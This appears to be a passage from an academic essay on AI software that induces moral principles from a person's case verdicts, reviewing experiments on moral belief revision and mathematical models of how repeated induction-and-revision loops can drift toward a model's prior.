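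A study with many users can vary the wording, source label and order of cases at the same time. Two versions of each make eight combinations, so 240 people would give only 30 per combination. But every comparison uses the whole sample, with 120 people seeing the generic wording and 120 the universal. If around 80% accept the principle, the margin of error on the difference between the wordings is about ten points, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the one philosophers showed in 2012, but not a five-point effect. The study would show how much the acceptance rate depends on presentation. Measuring the effect of the model's choice of S over C would require showing C to some users.

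## When the principle and a verdict conflict

Suppose Ana has accepted S, which permits a comforting lie to the patient who has asked for the truth, but then judges that this lie would be wrong. She can give up S or reword it, decide that the lie is acceptable after all, or keep both her principle and her verdict.

In the experiments closest to this situation, people usually gave up the principle rather than their verdict. But researchers had written those principles in advance as sweeping statements, whereas S already fits everything else Ana has said.

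### Ana and the patient

If Ana drops S, the extracting model can start again with her five verdicts, and C fits all of them. She can therefore give up S without changing any verdict, but she can't know that unless the software shows her C. If it only reports that S conflicts with her latest answer, she may think she has to weigh that one verdict against a principle supported by the other four, even though those four support C just as much.

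She could also reword S so that it doesn't excuse lies to people who have asked for the truth. The amended S fits all five verdicts, and so does C, but the two still give different answers in other cases. Suppose a woman with a serious illness tells her adult son that her test results were fine, to spare him weeks of anguish. He never asked, and he would be furious to find out. The amended S permits this lie, but C forbids it. Ana could keep adding an exception for every conflict, but S would eventually become a list of her verdicts. Formal models of reflective equilibrium handle this by explicitly weighting fit and simplicity.

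If Ana instead decides that the lie to the patient is acceptable, S fits all five verdicts and C no longer does. If the software had shown her C, she would have had no reason to reconsider, because C agrees with her first reaction to the patient case.

Finally, she can leave things as they are. If she reads S as a generic, like "ducks lay eggs", the patient is an exception and there is no contradiction. If she reads it as a rule for every case, S and her verdict can't both be true. Software that stores "accepts S" and "patient: wrong" doesn't record which reading she means.

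| Ana's response | Her verdict on the patient | Principle she now accepts | Which of the principles mentioned so far fit all five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops S | Wrong | None yet | C, amended S |
| Rewords S | Wrong | Amended S | C, amended S |
| Changes her verdict | Permissible | S | S, the rule about gaining nothing |
| Leaves the conflict | Wrong | S | C, amended S |

Only changing the verdict rules out C. It is also the only response that changes the evidence for the next round, so a designer should want to know how often people choose it and why.

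### Giving up the principle

The most direct evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) asked 5,776 people whether happiness and suffering count equally, whether total or average welfare matters, and whether to count people who might one day exist. The subject suits a study of conflict because its principles sound reasonable but often have consequences that people dislike. For instance, someone who thinks the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness has to prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living to a small, very happy one.

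In *Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022), 543 online participants endorsed as many principles as they liked and judged specific cases. (*Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, an earlier description of the experiment, gives 600 participants.) When a judgment conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, they could revoke the principle, revise the judgment, or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to revoke the principle than to revise the judgment, though some preferred to stay consistent with their principles.

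Schoenegger and Grodeck conclude that ordinary people put more weight on concrete cases than on principles. That probably explains part of why people revoked principles, but the set-up may also have encouraged it. Participants couldn't reword a principle, so someone who wanted to add an exception had to revoke it or choose one of the other two options. A principle can also conflict with several verdicts. If it conflicts with three, a person can restore consistency by giving up the principle or by changing all three verdicts. Someone who cared equally about cases and principles, and disliked changing her answers, would give up the principle.

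The experiment also varied whether people saw the principles or the cases first. Fewer people endorsed the two utilitarian principles when the cases came first. Order made no significant difference to endorsement of the control item, the Pareto principle (an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody), or the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. So seeing cases first can make people less likely to accept a principle. Ana always judges cases first, which may prevent some later conflicts between her verdicts and the principles.

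Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, measured how one case affects people's belief in a utilitarian principle. The principle was that, when lives are at stake, you should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this, many of them strongly. In the case, called Transplant, someone could save five dying patients by harvesting one person's organs. Almost everyone thinks that would be wrong.

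In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories. The last story was Transplant for some of them and a story with no moral content for the rest. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat the same answer. About six hours later, 67 of them came back, judged some other stories and rated the principle again. The second experiment repeated this with 373 people, of whom 117 provided usable data in both sessions, and added groups who rated the principle only when they came back.

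The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who had not read Transplant rated the principle higher than a randomly chosen person who had. If Transplant had no effect, every figure would be 50%.

| | Right after the stories | About six hours later | About six hours later, with no earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 71% | 66% | Not tested |
| Experiment 2 | 81% | 80% | 67% |

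(The figures for the first experiment are conversions from effects of 0.79 and 0.59 standard deviations.)

The people in the last column judged Transplant in the morning without anyone mentioning the principle, and they still supported the principle less in the evening. Horne and colleagues infer that people notice the inconsistency and revise the principle without prompting. The effect looks larger among those who had also rated the principle in the morning, but the two Transplant groups had only 36 and 26 people, so the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, asking Ana what she thinks of S immediately after a conflict may make her change of mind larger or help it last.

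These groups were small because only about a third of the participants returned. Those who dropped out had given similar ratings in the morning to those who returned, so the results are less likely to come from an unusual minority. But the margin of error on the first experiment's delayed effect is about half a standard deviation either way, so that result alone is compatible with almost no lasting effect. The second experiment makes a lasting effect much more plausible, at least over six hours.

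A bigger problem is that nobody rated the principle before reading Transplant. Horne and colleagues compared two groups, so they never saw anyone accept the principle and then back away from it. They acknowledge that the principle has more than one reading, and that killing an innocent person may not occur to everyone who agrees to "whatever means necessary", though they think it probably does because the sentence is about life and death. If it doesn't, people who haven't read Transplant take the same words to express a milder principle than people who have, and the two groups could rate it differently while holding identical moral views. Ana might likewise give up S because the patient shows her what she had agreed to, without changing her mind about anything.

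Horne and colleagues think their method works because it confronts people with their own judgment. People often dismiss or reinterpret outside evidence against their moral views. They can still escape this conflict by denying that the principle applies to the case, which Horne and colleagues expect mostly from people with strong convictions, especially convictions they have expressed in public. Ana could easily do this by saying that a patient who asks for the truth won't suffer seriously from hearing it. She would then keep both S and her verdict, and the software would record no conflict, although she had narrowed what "serious suffering" means.

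### Changing the verdict

People change their verdicts when they have another verdict to compare them with. *Fallible but improvable*, a paper for a 2026 conference, describes a pilot with 148 people, a first study with 451 and a main experiment with 1,313. In the main experiment, participants used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers regarded as morally equivalent, then judged them all again. In the first round, they rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs.

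One group saw the cases one at a time again. A second group saw both cases of a pair on the same screen. A third also saw them together, but first looked at their own earlier answers and said whether those answers were consistent. The first two columns of the table cover only the pairs that people had rated differently in the first round. The inconsistency score in the last column is the sum of the differences across all five pairs and can range from 0 to 25.

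| How people reconsidered | Ratings moved closer | Ratings became identical | Average fall in inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| Both cases on one screen | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Both on one screen, after a question about consistency | 66% | 51% | 48% |

Seeing the cases together clearly helped, but the question about consistency may not have added anything. It seems to help in the last column, but the ten-point difference was not statistically significant, and the other two columns show no gain. The 48% is also an average of each person's percentage change. The group's average score fell by 42% without the question and by 46% with it.

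Some of the improvement in the first two columns must be due to chance, because ratings that differ by accident the first time tend to differ less the second time. Chance doesn't explain the fall in the score, though, because the score includes the pairs that people had rated identically, and random changes would move those ratings apart about as much as they brought the others together.

Ana should therefore see the cases of the patient and the relative on the same screen. She allowed one comforting lie and rejected the other, and seeing both cases at once would make it easier to decide whether the difference between them matters. She would probably notice that the relative had said she wanted no bad news, while the patient had asked for the truth. If so, she has no inconsistency to fix, and the comparison leads her towards C.

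However, the study did not involve principles. Schmidt (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium without Principles*, argues that a person can judge two acts morally equivalent without committing to a principle or to a verdict on either act, so they can make their two ratings match without knowing what rule they are following. The experiment therefore shows that people like to treat similar cases alike, but not that they will change a verdict to fit a principle.

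Schmidt thinks it is different when someone gives a reason. On this view, someone who says an act is right because it has some feature accepts that any act with that feature is right because of it. If Ana explains the lie to her relative by saying "it prevented suffering", she already has a principle that conflicts with her verdict on the patient, without a model writing one. This seems too strict for the way people ordinarily give reasons. Someone who took the bus because it was raining hasn't committed herself to taking it whenever it rains. Still, a designer who asks people for their reasons should expect some conflicts to appear before the model writes its first principle.

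People also change their views over months of argument. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 students in an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 students who weren't taking it. At the start and end of the semester, the students rated issues such as eating meat, abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. They also rated how much each judgment was based on intuition or emotion, how much on deliberation, and how confident they were.

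On the 12 issues the course covered, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale than the other students' views, and the philosophy students were more likely to switch sides on an issue. They also came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition, and became more confident. Students who relied less on intuition by the end tended to have changed their views more. Greater reliance on deliberation was associated with more confidence but not with more change. Oktar and colleagues conclude that the course changed views mainly by giving students reasons to distrust their intuitions.

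The course probably did change their views, but the evidence for how it did so is weaker. Each one-point drop in a student's reported reliance on intuition was associated with only 0.04 points more change in her view, so even a three-point drop goes with only about an eighth of a point more change. Reliance on intuition was measured by a single question about one's own thinking, which is crude and could hide part of the link, but the measured link leaves most of the change unexplained. The cause could also run the other way, because a student who has abandoned her first reaction to eating meat will naturally report relying less on intuition. Half the philosophy students also spent part of their weekly discussions on how intuition can mislead. Oktar and colleagues found largely no effect of this, though they say the study may have been too small to detect one.

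The result does suggest a way the loop could change verdicts. If the software told Ana that people's reactions to lies depend on irrelevant details, she might trust her reaction to the patient less and let S decide. That could be good advice, but it would favour whichever principle happened to be on the screen. The students, by contrast, read arguments on both sides of each issue, and the instructor kept his own views private.

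### Conflicts that stay

In the paired-case experiment, people left 30% of their inconsistent pairs unchanged and made another 7% worse. Some participants may have disagreed with the researchers that the two cases were equivalent, and so had nothing to resolve. However, *Fallible but improvable* also reports that people left some inconsistencies in place even after openly recognising them. Recognition made a change more likely, but some people became more consistent without ever saying that they had been inconsistent.

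People may need help seeing the conflict. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with samples of the UK population, of 814 and 1,623 people, and found that participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own. The software could therefore describe an imaginary woman who accepts S and condemns the lie to the patient, and ask Ana whether that woman's views are consistent. If Ana says they aren't, the software can point out that she holds the same views. If she says they are, it should ask her why, because she may be thinking of an exception that nobody has written down.

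### Why an induced principle may fare differently

Participants in the population ethics experiment chose their principles from a list, and a principle chosen this way can conflict with many of the chooser's verdicts. A model that induces principles from a person's verdicts keeps only principles that fit those verdicts well, so conflicts will mostly involve exceptions and new cases.

This changes how much someone has to revise to be consistent. Suppose Ana has judged 20 cases, and S fits 19 of them. She can restore consistency by changing one verdict, or by giving up S and finding something else to account for the other 19. Changing the verdict is now the smaller revision, whereas in Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment, changing the principle often was. If people prefer to change as little as possible, they would drop principles that came from a list and keep induced ones, even if they cared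 about the cases equally in both situations.

The option to edit might matter as much. Someone who can add "unless the person has asked for the truth" has little reason to reject the whole principle. It would be a mistake to count her edit as either a rejection or an acceptance, because she keeps most of S but has refuted the version the model wrote.

In the population ethics experiment, participants who saw the cases second judged them with their principles fresh in mind, and many still stuck to their verdicts. But they had picked those principles themselves, while Ana reads S as a description of how she already thinks. If she reads S before she considers the patient's case, it may shape her first reaction, and she may approve the lie without noticing any conflict. A designer would then see few conflicts and conclude that S fits her well, which is another reason to present diagnostic cases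 first.

Transplant was also an unusually strong counterexample, since almost everyone rejects harvesting the organs and the principle allows no exceptions. Ana's patient is a milder case, and thoughtful people disagree about him. I expect fewer people to abandon S over him than turned against the utilitarian principle, and more to reword S or change their verdict. But none of these experiments gave people a principle induced from their own verdicts.

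### Which should give way

Some philosophers hold that people should keep the principle and reject the verdict. Lerner and Leslie describe a version of this view on which some moral propositions are self-evident, so that understanding them properly can be enough to justify believing them. Many of its supporters deny that judgments about particular cases can be self-evident. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests that a self-evident belief may entitle a person to reject every belief that competes with it. Peter Singer reads the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick as also basing ethics on the most abstract principles, those of justice, prudence and benevolence.

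The best argument for siding with the principle is that verdicts are easily distorted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Catherine Elgin's worry that what people accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy". The experiments with runaway boxcars support this worry, since the order of the cases changed even philosophers' verdicts. A person who considers an abstract principle has no vivid details to sway her. If she finds the principle compelling on its own, she can use it to correct her verdicts, which she could not do with a summary of them.

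S fails that last condition because the extracting model wrote it to fit Ana's verdicts, so any distortion in them carries over to S. Ana might find S self-evident once she reads it, but few people would find a claim about when lying is acceptable self-evident. To override her verdict on the patient, S would need other support, such as an argument that sparing people pain matters more than answering their questions honestly.

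On the other side, Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, defends the practice of using a specific claim about a described case as a counterexample to a general one. The simplest argument for it is logical. If S holds in every case, it implies that the lie to the patient is permissible, so Ana can't be more confident of S than she is of that. In terms of probability:

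*P(S) ≤ P(the lie is permissible) = 1 − P(the lie is wrong)*

If she is 90% sure that the lie is wrong, she can be at most 10% sure of S.

The inequality works in both directions. If Ana were 95% sure of S, she could be at most 5% sure that the lie is wrong, so the formula doesn't determine which belief she should revise. But S implies a verdict on every lie and every broken promise, including thousands she has never thought about, and it can't be more probable than the least probable of those verdicts. Her verdict on the patient concerns only one case, so unless S has strong independent support, she should usually be less sure of S than of a firm verdict.

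This argument doesn't apply to S read as a generic. It also assumes her confidence is reliable, although philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no less prone to order effects. A verdict she repeats when asked again later would carry more weight.

Both sides therefore have reason to let S yield to a firm and stable verdict on the patient. They disagree about principles that have independent support. A model could give S such support by adding arguments for it, but the case for S over the verdict would then rest on those arguments, and Ana would need to see the arguments for C as well.

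She doesn't have to decide at once. Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent* describes Carol, who says a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should go to prison for five years. When asked about a rich banker who steals $10,000,000, she first thinks of ten years, but then remembers her previous answer and says life. The essay calls this "false consistency" if she changed her answer only to be consistent, without examining either judgment. The five years may have been the mistake, in which case both her answers are now bad.

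Ana is under the same kind of pressure. She has just accepted S, so the easiest way to be consistent is to apply it to the patient. If the software lets her mark the conflict as open, it can ask her about the woman with the test results and a few similar cases before returning to the patient. By then she may know whether his case is an exception to S or a reason to give it up.

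## Where repeated cycles of induction and revision end up

Whichever way Ana settles the conflict over the patient, the loop can repeat. A designer would hope that each round brings the principle closer to what she thinks, but two mathematical models of repeated revision make different predictions about this. In the first, from philosophy, a person's starting judgments count in every round, and she usually settles on views close to them. In the second, from research on how languages change, the starting point matters less with every round, and the biases of whoever does the inferring eventually determine the outcome.

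### Revision that remembers the starting verdicts

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the back-and-forth between judgments and principles into a procedure that a computer can run. It needs a fixed list of sentences about a topic, each paired with its negation, and a record of which sentences imply which others. A person's commitments, *K*, are the sentences she accepts, and *K₀* is the set she started with. A theory, *T*, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The procedure gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

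*Z = a × fit(K, T) + b × systematicity(T) + c × faithfulness(K, K₀)*

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Each of the three measures equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a shortfall, so small shortfalls lower a measure only a little and large ones lower it a lot.

- For fit, *x* is the number of mismatches between the commitments and the theory's content, divided by the number of sentence pairs. A commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply counts as one mismatch. A sentence that the theory implies, but on which the person has no view, counts as 0.3.
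- For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle therefore gets full marks.
- For faithfulness, *x* is the number of starting commitments the person has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentence pairs. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The person first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. The process always stops because there are finitely many states and she can never return to one she has left. She cannot return because every change after the first choice of theory either raises the score or follows a change that did.

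Ana's situation can be represented by seven sentence pairs, one each for S and C and one for the permissibility of each of the five acts. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples (0.35 for fit, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), S and C both score 0.994 on her first four verdicts. The procedure picks one at random, and she then accepts everything it implies, including a verdict on whether the lie to the patient is permissible. That verdict depends on the random choice, but either choice brings her to a perfect equilibrium, with the maximum score of 1.

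If she has already judged that lie to be wrong, C scores 0.997 and S scores 0.982, so the procedure picks C and she keeps all five verdicts. But this only works if she compares the two. Suppose the software shows her only S, and she adjusts her commitments to it before considering another theory. Her best move is then to reverse her verdict on the patient, which slightly lowers faithfulness but makes the fit perfect, for a score of 0.998. If she sees C afterwards, she will reject it, because S now matches everything she believes. She stays in this stable state, although C would have given her a score of 1 without any reversal.

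She reverses the verdict because fit has more weight than faithfulness. If the weights were swapped, she would keep both S and her verdict on the patient, and the procedure would stop with the conflict unresolved.

Beisbart and colleagues found that runs of their procedure sometimes get stuck too, since each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. They started a small example, also with seven sentence pairs, from 500 random sets of commitments. 95% of the runs ended at the highest possible score, and in three-quarters of those the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% of the runs reached the highest score. These examples are tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to anyone's real moral outlook.

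The philosopher Richard Brandt, among others, objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it lets people keep the prejudices they started with. In this model, whether it does depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself, the topic or the person should determine that weight. A designer who builds the loop also has to choose a weight, perhaps without noticing, and sets it to zero if the software discards Ana's first answers as soon as she revises them.

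The model leaves out several things that matter in the loop. Ana can't reword S, because the list of sentences is fixed in advance. All her commitments carry the same weight, so she gives up a firm verdict as easily as a hesitant one. She also considers every theory the list allows, but in the loop she sees only what the extracting model writes.

The procedure doesn't make people agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. If many users started with different verdicts and reflected in this way, they would probably end with different principles.

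### Revision that forgets them

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modeled how a language changes over many steps as each learner acquires it from the previous one. Each learner sees some data *d* (a set of utterances), settles on a hypothesis *h* about the language behind it, and produces new data from that hypothesis. The next learner sees only the new data. In the loop of induction and revision, the hypotheses are principles and the data are verdicts. The extracting model infers a principle from Ana's verdicts, and Ana reads it before giving her next verdicts.

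Each learner has a prior, *P(h)*, which is how probable she considers each hypothesis before she sees any data. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence she would need before adopting that hypothesis. It needn't be innate, and anything that makes a hypothesis easier to reach contributes to it. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data:

*P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)*

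Here *P(d | h)* is the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is true, and *P(d)* is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. *P(h | d)* is the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners sample from the posterior, so a learner who gives a hypothesis a posterior of 70% adopts it 70% of the time.

Now suppose that, at some point in the chain, the chance that a learner holds each hypothesis happens to equal its prior. The data she produces will then have probability *P(d)*, by the definition of *P(d)*. The chance that the next learner adopts *h* is the posterior, averaged over all the data she might see:

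*Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h) Σ P(d | h) = P(h)*

The sums run over all possible data. The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the last uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So once the chain's distribution matches the prior, it stays there.

Each learner depends only on the one before, so the sequence of learners is a Markov chain. By a standard theorem, if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle on a fixed schedule, the probabilities of the hypotheses approach the same final values from any starting point. Intuitively, this happens because the first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior enters at every step.

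This result is unwelcome for a designer because the outcome may not reflect the person's original verdicts at all, even if each round draws flawless inferences from the latest ones.

### S and C over many rounds

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a person judges one diagnostic case in each round, and her verdict supports either S or C. The extracting model has a prior of 0.8 for S and 0.2 for C, perhaps because its training text mentions suffering more often than consent. It samples a principle from its posterior and shows it to her, and her next verdict agrees with that principle 90% of the time.

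Take someone who starts by siding with C. The posterior for C is

*(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69*

so the model shows her C 69% of the time and S 31% of the time. The chance that her next verdict sides with C is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or 65%. Had she sided with S, the model would have shown her C only 3% of the time, and the chance that her next verdict sided with C would have been 12%. Putting these together, her chance of siding with C after *n* rounds is

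*0.26 + 0.74 × 0.532ⁿ*

The 0.26 is the model's prior expressed in verdicts (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and 0.532 is the difference between 65% and 12% before rounding. The first row of the table shows this result, and each of the other rows shows the effect of changing one assumption.

| How the loop works | Still siding with C after one round | After two | After five | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
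| The model samples a principle from its posterior, using only her latest verdict | 65% | 47% | 29% | 26% |
| The same, but half the time she returns to her original verdict | 83% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| The model always shows the principle with the higher posterior | 90% | 82% | 66% | 50% |
| The model samples, but uses all her verdicts so far | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, someone who started by siding with S would also end up with a 26% chance of siding with C, so the loop would erase the difference between the two people. Even in the long run, though, about 18% of people would switch sides in any given round. A designer who checked only whether each principle fitted the person's latest verdict would find that 90% did, and might conclude that the loop was working well.

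This result assumes that the person has no memory, so her next verdict depends only on the principle she has just read, and that reading a principle amounts to adopting it. The 90% figure is therefore a very strong assumption, and nobody has measured it for induced principles. If her verdicts came only from her own settled view, regardless of what the software showed her, the chain would not move.

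Making her follow the principles more closely has a mixed effect. If she began with C and her verdicts matched the principle shown 99% of the time, she would still have a 79% chance of siding with C after five rounds, because the model would usually infer her principle correctly and she would usually keep it. But her long-run chance of siding with C would be lower, at 21%. If she followed every principle without fail, she would never leave C, because the model would infer it from her verdicts every time. In this example, the prior affects the result through the occasional verdict that doesn't match the principle shown.

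In the second row of the table, she remembers her original verdict and sometimes returns to it. This has the same effect as the faithfulness term in the philosophers' model, and it keeps her chance of siding with C at 76%. The tilt toward S remains, because someone who started with S would keep siding with S 92% of the time. If she returned to her original verdict in only one round in ten, her chance of siding with C would fall to 40%.

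In the third row, the model stops sampling and always shows the principle with the higher posterior. The prior then has no effect, because a single verdict for C is enough to outweigh it. The 50% comes entirely from the 10% of verdicts that don't match the principle, which move people from C to S as often as from S to C until the starting point no longer matters.

That result holds only if the prior isn't too strong and every case separates S from C. With a prior of 0.95 for S, one verdict would no longer outweigh the prior, so the model would show S every time and the person would side with C only 10% of the time. If half the cases don't separate S from C, the model has only its prior to go on in those rounds and shows S. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas for this situation imply that it would eventually show S about 92% of the time, more than its prior of 80%. A model that samples would still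 end at 80%, but sooner. Always showing the most probable principle could therefore exaggerate the model's bias when the cases are badly chosen, like Ana's first four, which don't separate S from C.

In the last row, the model keeps a complete record of what the person has said. The average stops falling after the first round, but each person's record fills up with verdicts that the model's principles helped to produce, and the model counts all of them as new evidence about her. It therefore grows more and more certain. In about 69% of cases it ends up sure that she holds C, and in the other 31% it ends up sure that she holds S, even though she sided with C every time at the start. To avoid this, the model would need to record which verdicts she gave before she had read any principle.

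### Chains of learners in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested the central prediction on people, though in areas far from ethics. In Kalish (2007), people learned mathematical functions in a chain, each from the previous person's answers. The chains converged on the learners' own biases, as predicted.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the same method to find out what a language model assumes. In one task, they told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more flips. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias and put the result into a new prompt, which began the next round. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for this and other tasks, such as predicting how long a man will live from his current age, or how long a cake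 takes to bake. In a task about cause and effect, the answers stopped changing systematically by the seventh or eighth round, and their final distributions looked much like those from earlier experiments with people.

In the coin experiment, GPT-4's predictions drifted towards 0 or 100 heads, as if it believed that most coins always land the same way. People in earlier experiments had shown the same pattern. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation, which doesn't require that belief. Suppose the model has no prior and scales up what it sees, so that 3 heads in 10 flips becomes 30 in 100. Ten new flips generated from that prediction usually won't give exactly 3 heads, so the number changes from round to round. If it reaches 0 or 10, it stays there, because a coin with a predicted bias of 0 or 1 always lands the same way. A chain that starts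 at 3 heads will end at 10 heads 30% of the time and at 0 the other 70%.

Their test is to start the chains from different points and see whether they end in the same place. If the model samples from a posterior, they should. If the outcome depends on the start, the model is probably choosing its answers in a nearly fixed way. They tried this on six models:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
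|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At an extreme that depended on the starting number, as simple scaling predicts |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Towards tails, because it avoided predicting all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads, from any start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Towards the low end, from any start |

When asked about life expectancy, all six models ended at similar answers from every starting point. So the same model can sample in one task and give nearly fixed answers in another. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently, but the test works on any model. The test matters for the loop because the two kinds of behaviour correspond roughly to the first and third rows of the table about S and C, and a designer can't tell from a single answer which one applies.

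A designer could use the method to estimate the extracting model's prior over principles before involving any users. One copy of the model would write a principle from some verdicts, and another would judge new cases by that principle. The designer would repeat these steps in many chains, each starting from different verdicts. If the chains kept ending at principles about suffering, the designer would have reason to expect the model to favor such principles when working from Ana's verdicts too. The estimate would apply only to that model, since different models extract different principles from the same data.

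Chains of free text also drift, and showing this doesn't require assuming that the model has a prior. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it). At each step, they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

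To measure the drift, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

*end = I + s × start*

If *s* is 1, differences between the starting texts stay the same size. If it is 0, all chains end at the same value. Perez and colleagues call 1 − |*s*| the strength of the attractor, the point towards which the chains move. The attractor is at *I* / (1 − *s*).

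They found such a point for every combination of model, instruction and property. Looser instructions produced stronger attraction, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Results after the first step often didn't predict later ones. For example, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic.

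The finding about instructions probably matters most for the loop of induction and revision. A model has far more freedom when asked for a general rule that might explain four verdicts than when asked to rephrase a sentence, and each extra verdict the rule has to fit reduces that freedom. However, Perez and colleagues measured properties of texts rather than the moral views in them, and no person took part in their chains after writing the first text.

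Some researchers think that a pull towards the model's prior can be useful. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study methods that improve a model's answers without outside feedback by searching for the most coherent set of answers. Their algorithm resamples the answer to one question at a time, given the current answers to all the others. They link this search to reflective equilibrium. What counts as coherent depends on the prior the model learned from its training text. They prove that, among a broad class of methods for keeping a model from overfitting a few labelled examples, using this prior gives the best worst-case guarantee.

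The proof measures a prior by how closely it matches the source of the correct answers. For questions of fact, a model trained on an enormous amount of text may well have the best prior available. On what Ana thinks about lying, the correct answers come from Ana, but the model's prior reflects what many other people have written. That prior would be a sensible first guess if her views were typical, but the more unusual they are, the more the pull toward it would distort them.

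### People in the loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied such loops in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with an AI system changed people's perceptual, emotional and social judgments and strengthened their existing biases. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. They say this is because AI systems tend to amplify the biases they pick up and because people perceive AI systems differently from other people.

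This is the best evidence here that a loop can change the person as well as the text passing through it. In these experiments, the bias that grew was one people already had, whereas the model's prior in the illustration with S and C was fixed in advance and had nothing to do with the person. If the extracting model exaggerates Ana's slight leaning towards preventing suffering, and she then moves towards the exaggerated version, she might drift a long way in a direction she would recognise as her own.

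The 90% in the illustration, which is how often a person's next verdict agrees with the principle she has read, could also become a design target. Methods that learn from people's choices work better when people choose in the way the method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) therefore proposes training people, and designing the questions they answer, so that they conform more closely to a chosen mathematical model of preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour.) The paper tests three such methods on tasks that require a series of decisions. One method, which changes how the question is asked, increased conformity, but the effect was significant only for some of the preference models and settings.

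This may be harmless when teaching a robot a task, because people can have a clear goal but express it clumsily. In the loop, the same technique would make the extracting model look more accurate even if it had learned nothing about the person. If Ana's answers become easier to predict from S after she has practised applying S, the improvement may be due to the practice.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes what could happen when many people share one model. The paper defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and sets out a formal model of a group of people and AI systems that update their beliefs on each other's. Everyone tries to estimate the same quantity, and the outcome depends on a threshold:

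*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1*

*N* is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees to which the people and the AI systems trust each other. The paper shows 15 simulations with the left side at each of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0, they still tended that way, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in every simulation. Larger groups cross the threshold at lower levels of trust. With 101 agents, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough.

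The simulations contain no real people, so we can infer little about any actual group from the exact threshold. But a similar problem occurs in the loop when the extracting model keeps every verdict. Opinions that have already influenced each other count again as if they were independent, and confidence grows faster than the evidence. A company could cause this on a larger scale by training its next extracting model on the verdicts of people who had used the current one.

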